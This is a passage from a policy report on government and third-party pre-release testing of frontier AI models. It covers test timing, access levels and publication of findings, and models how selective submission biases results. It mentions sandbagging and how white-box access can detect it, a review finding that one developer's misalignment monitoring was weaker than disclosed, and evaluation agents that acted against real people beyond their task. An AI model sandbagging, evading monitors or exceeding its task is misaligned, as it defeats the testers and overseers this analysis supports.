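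On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. Google didn't answer when the magazine asked whether the British or American institute had examined the model (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*), although it had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini. On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the report was missing because the release was "experimental". Doshi said the company wanted to collect feedback and improve the model first, and would publish a model card when it launched the finished product.

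The card appeared on April 16, 22 days after the release. It had a brief section on safety tests and did not mention outside testers, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. On April 28 Google added a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations. Google concluded in it that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

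Four months later, on August 29, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter from 60 members of the UK Parliament, who accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever label it carries, and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. They also asked it to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the exact dates (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

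Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments. A spokesperson said its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The company told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI and with outside groups including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that UK AISI had received it only after the March 25 release.

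That last detail makes Google's statement misleading about when Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested, though it was accurate about who had tested it. Readers told that a government institute checks models as part of Google's "development process" would naturally assume that the check comes before the public gets the model.

It is less clear whether Google broke its pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. One commitment was to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves a company free to decide that no government test is needed. Even the campaigners at PauseAI argued only that Google had violated the spirit of that commitment. They had a stronger case on another one, under which companies explain how, "if at all", governments take part in assessing their models.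 Google could have kept that commitment in March by stating that no government had tested the model yet.

UK AISI could do little about the timing because it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A test after release still has some value, because Google runs Gemini on its own computers and could have fixed a flaw or withdrawn the model. Google's own evaluations also put the model below the danger level, so the late access may have done no harm. But if UK AISI had disagreed, it would have done so after the public already had access to the model.

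Like Google, OpenAI published late, issuing the report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after the tool's release. By late August 2025, xAI had published no report on Grok 4, which it had released in July.

### How long testers get

According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any frontier developer had ever given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

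In one to three weeks, testers can try known attacks and run existing benchmarks, which tends to uncover obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to design a new test for an unfamiliar ability, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. A short test can still find something serious, as the GPT-5.5 jailbreak did in six hours. But a short test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have run out of time before they found the right approach.

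The US executive order of June 2026 addresses the same problem from the government's side. Some industry officials had pushed to cut the May draft's 90-day limit to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing from a Washington lobbying firm. Trump called off the signing of that draft and less than two weeks later signed a version with a 30-day limit.

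The pace of releases in 2026 explains why developers objected to 90 days. OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.5 on April 23 and released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 77 days later. To give the government 90 days with GPT-5.6, OpenAI would have had to hand it over by April 10, almost two weeks before launching GPT-5.5, and earlier still if trusted partners were to get it before the public. The government would have received an early snapshot, if one existed at all. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to hold the finished model back for three months, and a rival might have released something better by then. With a 30-day window, OpenAI would have had until June 9 to hand the model over.

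Anthropic kept up a similar pace. It released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, and released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on September 1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. If each developer had used the full 90 days for every model, the testers would have spent much of the year testing snapshots of models whose predecessors had only just reached customers.

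On these figures, thirty days is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves no spare time. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the order's maximum is about the minimum considered appropriate under the EU code. The order's scheme covers only hacking ability, so there is less to test in that time. Even so, Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during 20 business days, so a developer that gave the government the full period might still release a different version from the one tested.

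Testers may also be unable to use the time they are given. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had acted against real people, well beyond the task it had set them. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened control of internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs such tests. It resumed most of its work in the last days of September, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5.1 came out during the pause, so even if Anthropic had submitted it in late August, UK AISI could not have run the tests most relevant to the model's hacking skills.

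For some risks, any test date tied to release is too late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. A company may use a model on its own code months before customers see it. An early snapshot is the right version to test for that use, because it is the one employees are running. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model has to complete before employees can use it. The order's 30-day window gives the government no comparable opportunity to test a model before internal use.

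### What each kind of access can rule out

Two testers given the same model for four weeks can reach very different conclusions if only one of them can examine its internals. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where testers see only inputs and outputs; grey-box access, where they can also see or adjust some of the internals; and white-box access, where they can examine and alter everything. Testing cannot prove that a dangerous ability is absent, whatever the access, but each kind of access makes certain explanations for a clean result less plausible.

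| Access | What testers can do | What a clean result makes less likely | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Ask questions as a customer would | An ordinary user gets dangerous help easily | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Black-box, with safeguards reduced | Ask without refusals or filters, and sometimes read the model's reasoning | The model has an obvious dangerous ability | Rare answers, hidden triggers, abilities that need better elicitation |
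| Grey-box | Retrain the model on chosen data, and read answer probabilities and filter scores | An attacker could bring out a dangerous ability with modest retraining | Behavior that shows up only in the model's inner workings |
| White-box | Inspect and change the model's inner workings | The model is hiding an ability or underperforming on purpose | Whatever current methods of inspection cannot detect |

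Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, but this is still black-box access because testers only send requests and read answers. If such a model fails to plan a cyberattack, testers have to work out whether it lacked the ability or they prompted it poorly, and its written reasoning can help them tell. A model that tries three sensible approaches and gets stuck has probably reached its limit, while one that decides early on to give a vague answer may be able to do more.

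The finished product still needs its own test. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Testers can better measure what both models can do by testing Mythos, but they have to test Fable to find out how well its extra safeguards work.

Black-box testing is inherently limited because nobody can try every question. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a product with millions of users would produce it regularly. Grey-box access can help because it may let testers read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. Testers can use these to calculate the chance of that answer without waiting for it to appear.

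Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on chosen examples. A few hundred suitable examples sometimes bring out abilities that prompts alone do not. Fine-tuning is therefore especially useful for estimating what a determined attacker could get from a model that has been stolen or openly published, or that customers are allowed to fine-tune.

White-box access, the deepest kind, lets testers watch a model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it works, and look for patterns associated with deception or with knowledge it isn't using. This matters most for detecting sandbagging, where a model performs worse than it can during a test, because questions and answers alone may not distinguish a model that sandbags well from a weak one. White-box methods have uncovered sandbagging in open-weight models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator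 had tried them on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues. They relied on public information, so they could have missed a confidential arrangement.

Companies have real reasons to limit testers' access. Log-probabilities can let a skilled outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design, and fuller access makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who works with several developers may also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface or on the premises. They consider grey-box access already feasible for frontier developers.

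Testers can learn things from a company's documents that they cannot learn from the model alone. They can use a list of dangerous topics in the training data to decide where to look, and the company's internal results to judge whether their own findings are unusual. Companies can share this information in more or less detail. OpenAI once assured METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR had to take it on trust. With the full internal reports, METR could have looked for mistakes in how OpenAI ran its tests.

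Government testers have had unusually good access to information about safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters work, the scores they assign and their known weaknesses. This lets testers go straight to the likely gaps, so their failure to get past a filter is better evidence that it works than the same failure by testers without this information. But Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have told outside evaluators more than the basics about training data.

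More access of one kind only partly makes up for a lack of another. Log-probabilities save some time because testers need fewer samples, but a full set of internal reports is of little use to a team with no time to read it. Hidden triggers are very hard to find from the outside, even for someone who knows everything about the training data. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. Even the lowest, which they consider suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, includes at least 20 business days. By that standard, UK AISI's week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short, whatever other access Anthropic gave it.

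## What happens to the findings

Even a long test of the right version achieves little if nobody acts on the result. CAISI normally tells the developer what its testers found before telling anyone else outside CAISI, and any change the developer makes in response is voluntary under the agreements. Specialists from other agencies may learn of the result through the TRAINS Taskforce. The White House may also learn of it, because CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to an office there, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

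People outside that group learn of a finding only if someone chooses to share it. The developer can describe it in a system card, in its own words. Neither customers nor rival developers have a right to be told, even though a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another's.

Findings under Executive Order 14409 may reach even fewer people. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the senator reads the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A company that submitted a model could then learn only that the model had crossed the threshold, not which classified tasks it had solved. Engineers would find it hard to fix a problem with so little information.

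### Powers that testers lack

A tester that discovers a serious flaw may want the developer to fix it or delay the release, or may want the public to know. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a fix or a delay, but a government body doesn't need authority over a company to publish its own results.

Testers cannot require fixes, which matters most when a fix is expensive. Developers do fix flaws voluntarily, as OpenAI did after UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5. Engineers can often block a newly discovered trick by adjusting a filter. But if the problem is a dangerous capability in the model itself, they may have to retrain it, and the company may decide that the filter is good enough even if the testers disagree.

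A power to delay a launch would help even when nobody yet knows how to fix the flaw. If testers discover two days before a launch that a model can break into a common type of industrial control system, the engineers probably can't fix the problem in time, but a delay of a few weeks would give the owners of those systems more time to protect them. The order's 30-day limit does not provide that time, because the order does not require the company to wait for the result.

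Publishing the findings can partly make up for the lack of both powers. A hospital that reads a warning can postpone connecting the model to its records, and an insurer can ask its clients whether they use it. A developer that expects a critical report also has more reason to fix the flaw first. But attackers can read a warning about an unfixed flaw too, so testers sometimes have to choose between telling users about the flaw and keeping it from attackers.

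| Testing arrangement | Can it require a fix? | Can it delay a release? | Can it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | No | No | It did until June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to pause |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | The tests are classified, and officials decide who sees the assessments |
| UK AISI | No | No | It does, but how much say developers have is unclear |

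Other parts of the US government do have coercive powers, such as the export controls officials used against Anthropic's models in June 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) even calls the administration's arrangements a "de facto" licensing system. A finding that reaches an official with such powers could therefore have consequences that no testing agreement mentions. But that official decides whether to act on it, so the public can't assume that a model on the market has satisfied its testers.

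### The American record on publication

The US testers used to publish some of their work on American models. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI later published its evaluations of DeepSeek's models.

NIST reported completing more than 40 evaluations. Not all of them were published, and NIST did not say how many were. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an online log of federal actions, mistakenly describes them all as published.

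In May 2026 the government began removing information. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Six days later the announcement was gone. Rozen's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The deletion did not end the agreements, but it removed an official description of them.

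On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, amid worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

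Two members of Congress later wrote to the administration about the instruction, but their letters add little independent evidence that it was given, because both cite the Journal's article. Budd wrote on June 26. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote on August 13 and asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the reported block on publication and the removal of documents about the testing agreements (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November provides better support, since it reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. It is therefore fairly clear that publication largely stopped, but claims about who ordered the halt and why rest mainly on the Journal's unnamed sources.

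The halt was not total, at least in July. Khanna's own letter quotes an evaluation from that month, available on NIST's website, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI and UK AISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI could evidently still publish findings on hacking by a Chinese model that anyone could download.

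Khanna's main complaint was about CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited reports that the latest evaluations no longer covered this. If those reports are right, the public has lost information even about models whose developers had no say over the tests.

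### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework called for by the executive order. It did not release the document or the measures it would use to test models, and gave no date for companies to begin using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the White House also withheld the framework itself, which is not classified, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

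According to Constantin, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, and describes a coalition from the left and right that wanted the document published. Small companies have to guess at the procedure, while large ones that know it can plan their tests and launches around it.

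The secrecy also makes it harder to interpret anything companies disclose. If a developer announced that its new model was not a covered frontier model, readers would not know how far below the threshold it fell or what the developer had promised to do if the model crossed it. In October, Conner's list of open questions still included which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters directly to UK AISI.

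The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, tried to obtain the document under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the nonprofit had sued several agencies by September 3. The government responded quickly with 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions, science adviser Michael Kratsios and Chief Technology Officer Ethan Klein. Deana El-Mallawany, the nonprofit's lead counsel, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

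Later in September the two sides reached an agreement, but it did not lead to the framework's release. In November the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, wrote to the nonprofit declining to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Federal law allows agencies to withhold some unclassified material, including trade secrets and certain internal deliberations, so the refusal may be lawful. But it meant that three months after the White House declared the framework finished, the public could not check whether the government was following it.

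### Publication in Britain

UK AISI is more open, and its publications have become more specific over time. In May 2024 it published results for five models that were already on the market, but identified them only by color. By 2026 it was publishing findings about named models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. It also disclosed the August incident that led it to pause its riskiest hacking tests.

Public accounts of the GPT-5.5 jailbreak describe how long it took to develop and how broadly it worked, but omit the prompts, which would have helped attackers. There seems to be less reason to keep basic facts about a test private after a model's release. The public learned of UK AISI's late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro when Google disclosed it, five months after the launch. The institute could have disclosed this in a routine notice in April.

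It is also unclear how much say developers have over what UK AISI publishes. A company might have the right to check a draft for trade secrets, or to object to a whole report, and a reader would interpret the same mild wording differently in each case. A future government could also end UK AISI's openness, as the US government did with CAISI's.

### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy makes testing safer and more accurate. A full account of how a model helped design a biological weapon could help someone build one. If testers publish their questions, developers can train models on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and the test no longer shows what the models can do. A company that knew the exact threshold for a covered frontier model could tune its model to score just below it.

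Companies also have a legitimate interest in secrecy. A report on an unreleased model can reveal its design, its launch date or a research method rivals have not discovered. It can also embarrass a company over a flaw its engineers fixed before release. A developer that expects everything it shows the testers to become public will probably show them less. This last concern is the hardest to test, because outsiders can't observe what companies would have shared under other rules.

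These reasons justify withholding particular details, but they apply much less to the fact that a test took place. In the framework, for example, a classified threshold protects the benchmark from gaming, but a description of who reviews a model, how long they get and whom they tell would not help anyone pass the test.

Another argument against secrecy, made by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. The science of whether an AI system might escape human control is young, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. A buyer can trust a car's crash rating without seeing the raw data because engineers agree on how to run the test. AI evaluators have no such agreement on many of the risks they study, so a verdict without the supporting evidence is much less informative.

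### What an outside reviewer saw at Anthropic

Government testers rarely explain what they left out of their public reports, but the private evaluator METR does. Its reviews of Anthropic show how much withheld material can matter. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and kept a fuller version internal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

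The three METR researchers worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They considered the report's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

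The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The verdict of low risk still stood, but there was less reason to expect it to last. Good monitoring may keep working as models improve, but if the risk is low because the models are limited, the next model could change that.

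This is one review of one company, and Anthropic deserves some credit for making it possible. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text, and did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions. METR disclosed all this at the top of the review.

METR's next project gave it much deeper access but left the public with less of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR used its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and added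 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions were a serious loss because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders could not check. Government testers face a worse version of this problem because the classified knowledge and company secrets that make their judgment valuable are also the hardest to share.

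An accompanying review found another gap between public and private versions. In its public report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the central estimate in the private report was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible but sounded more certain than the analysis behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

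### Facts that testers could publish safely

Most of what the public needs to judge a government test is administrative information. After a model is released, CAISI and UK AISI could publish its name and the test dates without revealing the developer's launch plans. They could also publish which snapshot they tested, what kind of access they had, and which broad categories of risk they tested for. This information would be of little use to attackers or competitors.

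| Fact about a test | Main risk of publishing it | How to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and dates | Reveals launch plans | Wait until the release |
| Kind of access and risks covered | Hints at what the testers did not check | Use broad categories |
| Whether the developer could edit the report | Very little | Use a standard statement |
| Whether serious concerns remained at release | Points attackers to a weakness and hurts the developer | Omit technical details, and delay if an urgent fix is under way |
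| Prompts, exploits and test questions | Helps attackers and spoils the test | Keep secret, or release long afterward |

Companies already accept some of these disclosures from a private evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks of AI agents inside the companies. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This statement assures readers that no hidden finding contradicts the text, without exposing any secrets. Four competitors joined on those terms, so a similar statement in a CAISI report is unlikely to drive them all away.

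A list of tested models would be useful even without results, because it would help researchers work out whether developers submit their safest models or their most dangerous ones. It could not include models that companies use only internally, although the testers could publish a yearly count of those. Some companies would surely present their place on the list as an endorsement, so each entry should state that the testers did not certify the model as safe.

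Publishing results is harder, partly because readers can also draw conclusions from what is left out. If CAISI announced that nine models had raised no serious concerns and published nothing about a tenth, readers would infer that the tenth had raised some. Its developer would lose confidentiality, and attackers would know which model to probe for weaknesses. If CAISI published only bad results, readers couldn't tell a model that had passed from one that had never been tested. CAISI can avoid both problems by agreeing with developers, before any test begins, to publish the same few facts about every model it tests, whatever the results.

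## How much a clean test result shows

Government testing stops a dangerous model only if four steps succeed in turn. The developer has to submit the model, the testers have to get a version with the same danger as the one planned for release, the test has to detect that danger, and someone has to fix the model or hold it back. A failure at any step lets the model through, so the success rates multiply:

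Share of dangerous models stopped = coverage × version match × sensitivity × action

Each term after the first is a share of the models counted in the previous one. Coverage is the share of all dangerous models that developers submit for testing. Version match is the share of submitted models whose tested version has the same danger the released version would have. Sensitivity is the share of those that the test flags. Action is the share of flagged models that the developer, or an official with the power to intervene, fixes or withholds before release.

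If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, testing stops only 41% of dangerous models. A high success rate at one step also can't make up for a low rate at another. If developers submit half of the dangerous models, testing can't stop more than half, however good the test is.

Voluntary participation directly affects coverage, version match and action, because the developer decides which models to submit, in which version, and what to do about the findings. It also affects sensitivity, because the developer decides how much time and access testers get. But sensitivity also depends on the quality of the available tests, which a law requiring developers to submit their models would not improve.

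The formula leaves out some benefits, such as fixes that developers make before submitting a model and warnings that help others prepare. It also counts a model as either dangerous or not, although danger is usually a matter of degree.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose companies build 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are safe. They submit 5 of the dangerous models and 81 of the safe ones for testing, always in the version they plan to release. The test flags 80% of the dangerous models submitted and mistakenly flags 5% of the safe ones.

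The test therefore flags 4 of the 5 dangerous models and about 4 of the 81 safe ones. About 78 models pass, and one of them (1.3%) is dangerous. If developers had submitted all 100 models, about 88 would have passed, and 2 of them (2.3%) would have been dangerous. Anyone who looked only at the models that passed would conclude that the voluntary scheme worked better than testing every model.

But developers held back 14 models, 5 of which (36%) are dangerous. The test also missed one, so 6 of the 10 dangerous models go unflagged, compared with 2 if developers had submitted every model. The voluntary scheme therefore misses three times as many dangerous models, even though it has a better record among the models it tested.

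Part of that better record comes from which models were submitted, not from the test. Only 5.8% of the submitted models were dangerous to begin with, compared with 10% of all models. The tested models would have looked safer than the industry as a whole even if the test had passed every one of them.

The evidence the test itself adds is easier to see as odds. A dangerous model passes 20% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time, so a pass cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to about a fifth of what they were (0.20 ÷ 0.95 = 0.21). This holds whichever models developers submit, provided the test works equally well on all of them. Developers' choice of which models to submit changes the starting odds, which outsiders usually don't know.

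Developers still have to fix the dangers that the test finds. If they fix 3 of every 4 dangerous models that it flags, they fix 3 of the 10, and the other 7 reach the public. The formula gives the same answer: 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3. If testers had received a version without the danger for one in five of the dangerous models they tested, the share stopped would fall from 30% to 24%.

By the same formula, a perfect test would raise the share stopped from 30% to 37.5%, while using the existing test on every model would raise it to 60%. In this example, a government would do more good by persuading developers to submit the untested models than by paying for a better test.

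### When developers submit their most worrying models

If developers instead favor the models that worry them most, they might submit 90% of the dangerous models and 50% of the safe ones, reversing the two earlier rates. With everything else the same, the testers would see 9 dangerous models and 45 safe ones. Fractions of a model are long-run averages.

| | Developers submit everything | Developers favor safe models | Developers favor dangerous models |
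|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and safe models submitted | 10 and 90 | 5 and 81 | 9 and 45 |
| Dangerous share of models that pass | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Dangerous share of untested models | No untested models | 36% | 2.2% |
| Dangerous models that go unflagged | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2.8 of 10 |
| Dangerous models released unfixed | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4.6 of 10 |

In this case, models that passed are more likely to be dangerous than in either of the other two cases, and nearly twice as likely to be dangerous as models that nobody tested. Even so, the scheme protects the public almost as well as testing every model would. A hospital that bought only government-tested models would be making a mistake, but the same policy would be very sensible if developers tended to submit safe models for testing.

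The hospital could not tell from the test results alone which case it was in. Even if the government published the share of models it flagged, a high figure could mean either that developers were submitting their most worrying models or that the industry's models were generally dangerous. To tell these apart, the hospital would need to know something about the models developers held back.

An average over all untested models can also hide differences between companies. A model that a careful company did not submit for testing may be safer than one that passed, while a model from a careless company that submits nothing may be much more dangerous.

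### Choosing among several versions

A developer could improve its chance of getting a clean result by testing several candidate versions of a model. Suppose that all five versions of a model are dangerous, and that each independently has a 20% chance of passing. The chance that the test flags all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This leaves about a 67% chance that at least one passes, and the developer can release that one with a clean result.

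Real variants give a developer less of an advantage than this, because their results are correlated. The variants usually share most of their training, so a danger in one is likely to take much the same form in the others, and a question that exposes it in one will often expose it in all. If all five always passed or failed together, the chance that at least one passed would be 20%, the same as for a single variant. If they passed or failed together half the time and independently the other half, that chance would be 44%.

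Singh and colleagues found that two identical copies of one model got different scores on Chatbot Arena, so scores depend partly on luck. When they simulated choosing the best of many variants, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one whose developer submitted only one model. The size of the advantage is less certain, because their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

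Readers can correct for this kind of choice if they know about it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes a salesman who knows many facts about a product but can report only a few. He reports the most favorable ones, and a rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. Similarly, someone who knows that a developer tried five independent versions can discount the result. A dangerous model gets at least one pass in five tries 67% of the time and a safe model almost always does, so the pass reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by only about a third, compared with almost four-fifths for a pass on a single try.

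Selected evidence can still be useful to someone who corrects for the selection. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) proves that the best results from a large set can be more or less informative than the same number of random results, depending on how the results are distributed. But people seem to find the correction hard. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment based on the same theory, in which players acting as researchers could choose which evidence to show an evaluator. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators did not, and the researchers always gained from being able to choose.

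### Why silence might reveal the dangerous models

Some economic theory suggests that selective publication should not mislead anyone for long. If customers treat silence as bad news, a company with a good result will publish it, which makes the companies that stay silent look worse. The best of those then has a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Economists call this unraveling.

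Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box has room for 100 apples but not how many are in it. The seller knows the number and may stay silent, but may not lie. If the seller says a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

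The seller in Grossman's model has no competitors and will never meet the buyers again, so the result doesn't depend on competition or concern for reputation. Milgrom reached the same conclusion in a more general model, in which buyers are extremely skeptical when information is missing, so the seller discloses everything.

Suppose five AI developers have had their models tested and received safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Customers value each developer that hasn't published its score at the average for all the developers that haven't. At first that average is 60, so the developers with 100 and 80 gain by publishing. The other three then average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The last two average 30, so the one with 40 publishes, and everyone knows that the remaining developer scored 20.

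If developers with good results published them and customers avoided the developers that didn't, a government would hardly need to require disclosure.

### Why companies can stay silent

The argument depends on demanding conditions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight, including that sellers know their own quality, that disclosure costs nothing, that quality varies along a single scale, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. The paper notes that many markets do not meet these conditions. Highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones do not, and restaurants usually did not show customers their hygiene reports until the law required it.

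One reason companies stay silent is the cost of publishing. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, reviewed research that began with his 1983 article. If publishing costs a company money, for instance by giving competitors useful information, companies publish good news and withhold bad news, even when investors correctly treat silence as a bad sign.

Suppose publishing is as bad for each of the five developers as losing 15 points. The three with the highest scores still gain by publishing. The developer that scored 40 would end up with 25, so it does better to stay silent alongside the one that scored 20 and be judged at their average of 30. Customers then can't tell which of the two scored 40 and which scored 20.

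A company may also have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not hurt their companies' future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the managers have any information. More generally, *Certification Design with Common Values* explains that if some sellers do not know the quality of their own goods, low-quality sellers can keep quiet and hide among them.

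Suppose publication is free again and the example also includes five untested developers, whose models would score 60 on average. The developers with scores of 100, 80 and 60 publish. Those with 40 and 20 stay silent, as do the five with nothing to report, and customers value all seven at about 51. The two weak developers gain because customers value them above their scores, while the untested ones lose a little because customers suspect them of hiding low scores.

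According to Dranove and Jin, a seller with a good result today may worry that customers will expect to see the next one too, which could be worse. The same worry could easily arise with AI, since a developer that announces a clean government test for one model would invite questions if it said nothing about its successor.

Disclosure can also damage a whole industry. Cigarette makers were reluctant to publicize the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful. A developer that advertised its model as less useful for making weapons than its rivals' models would remind customers that such models can help make weapons.

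### An experiment on silence

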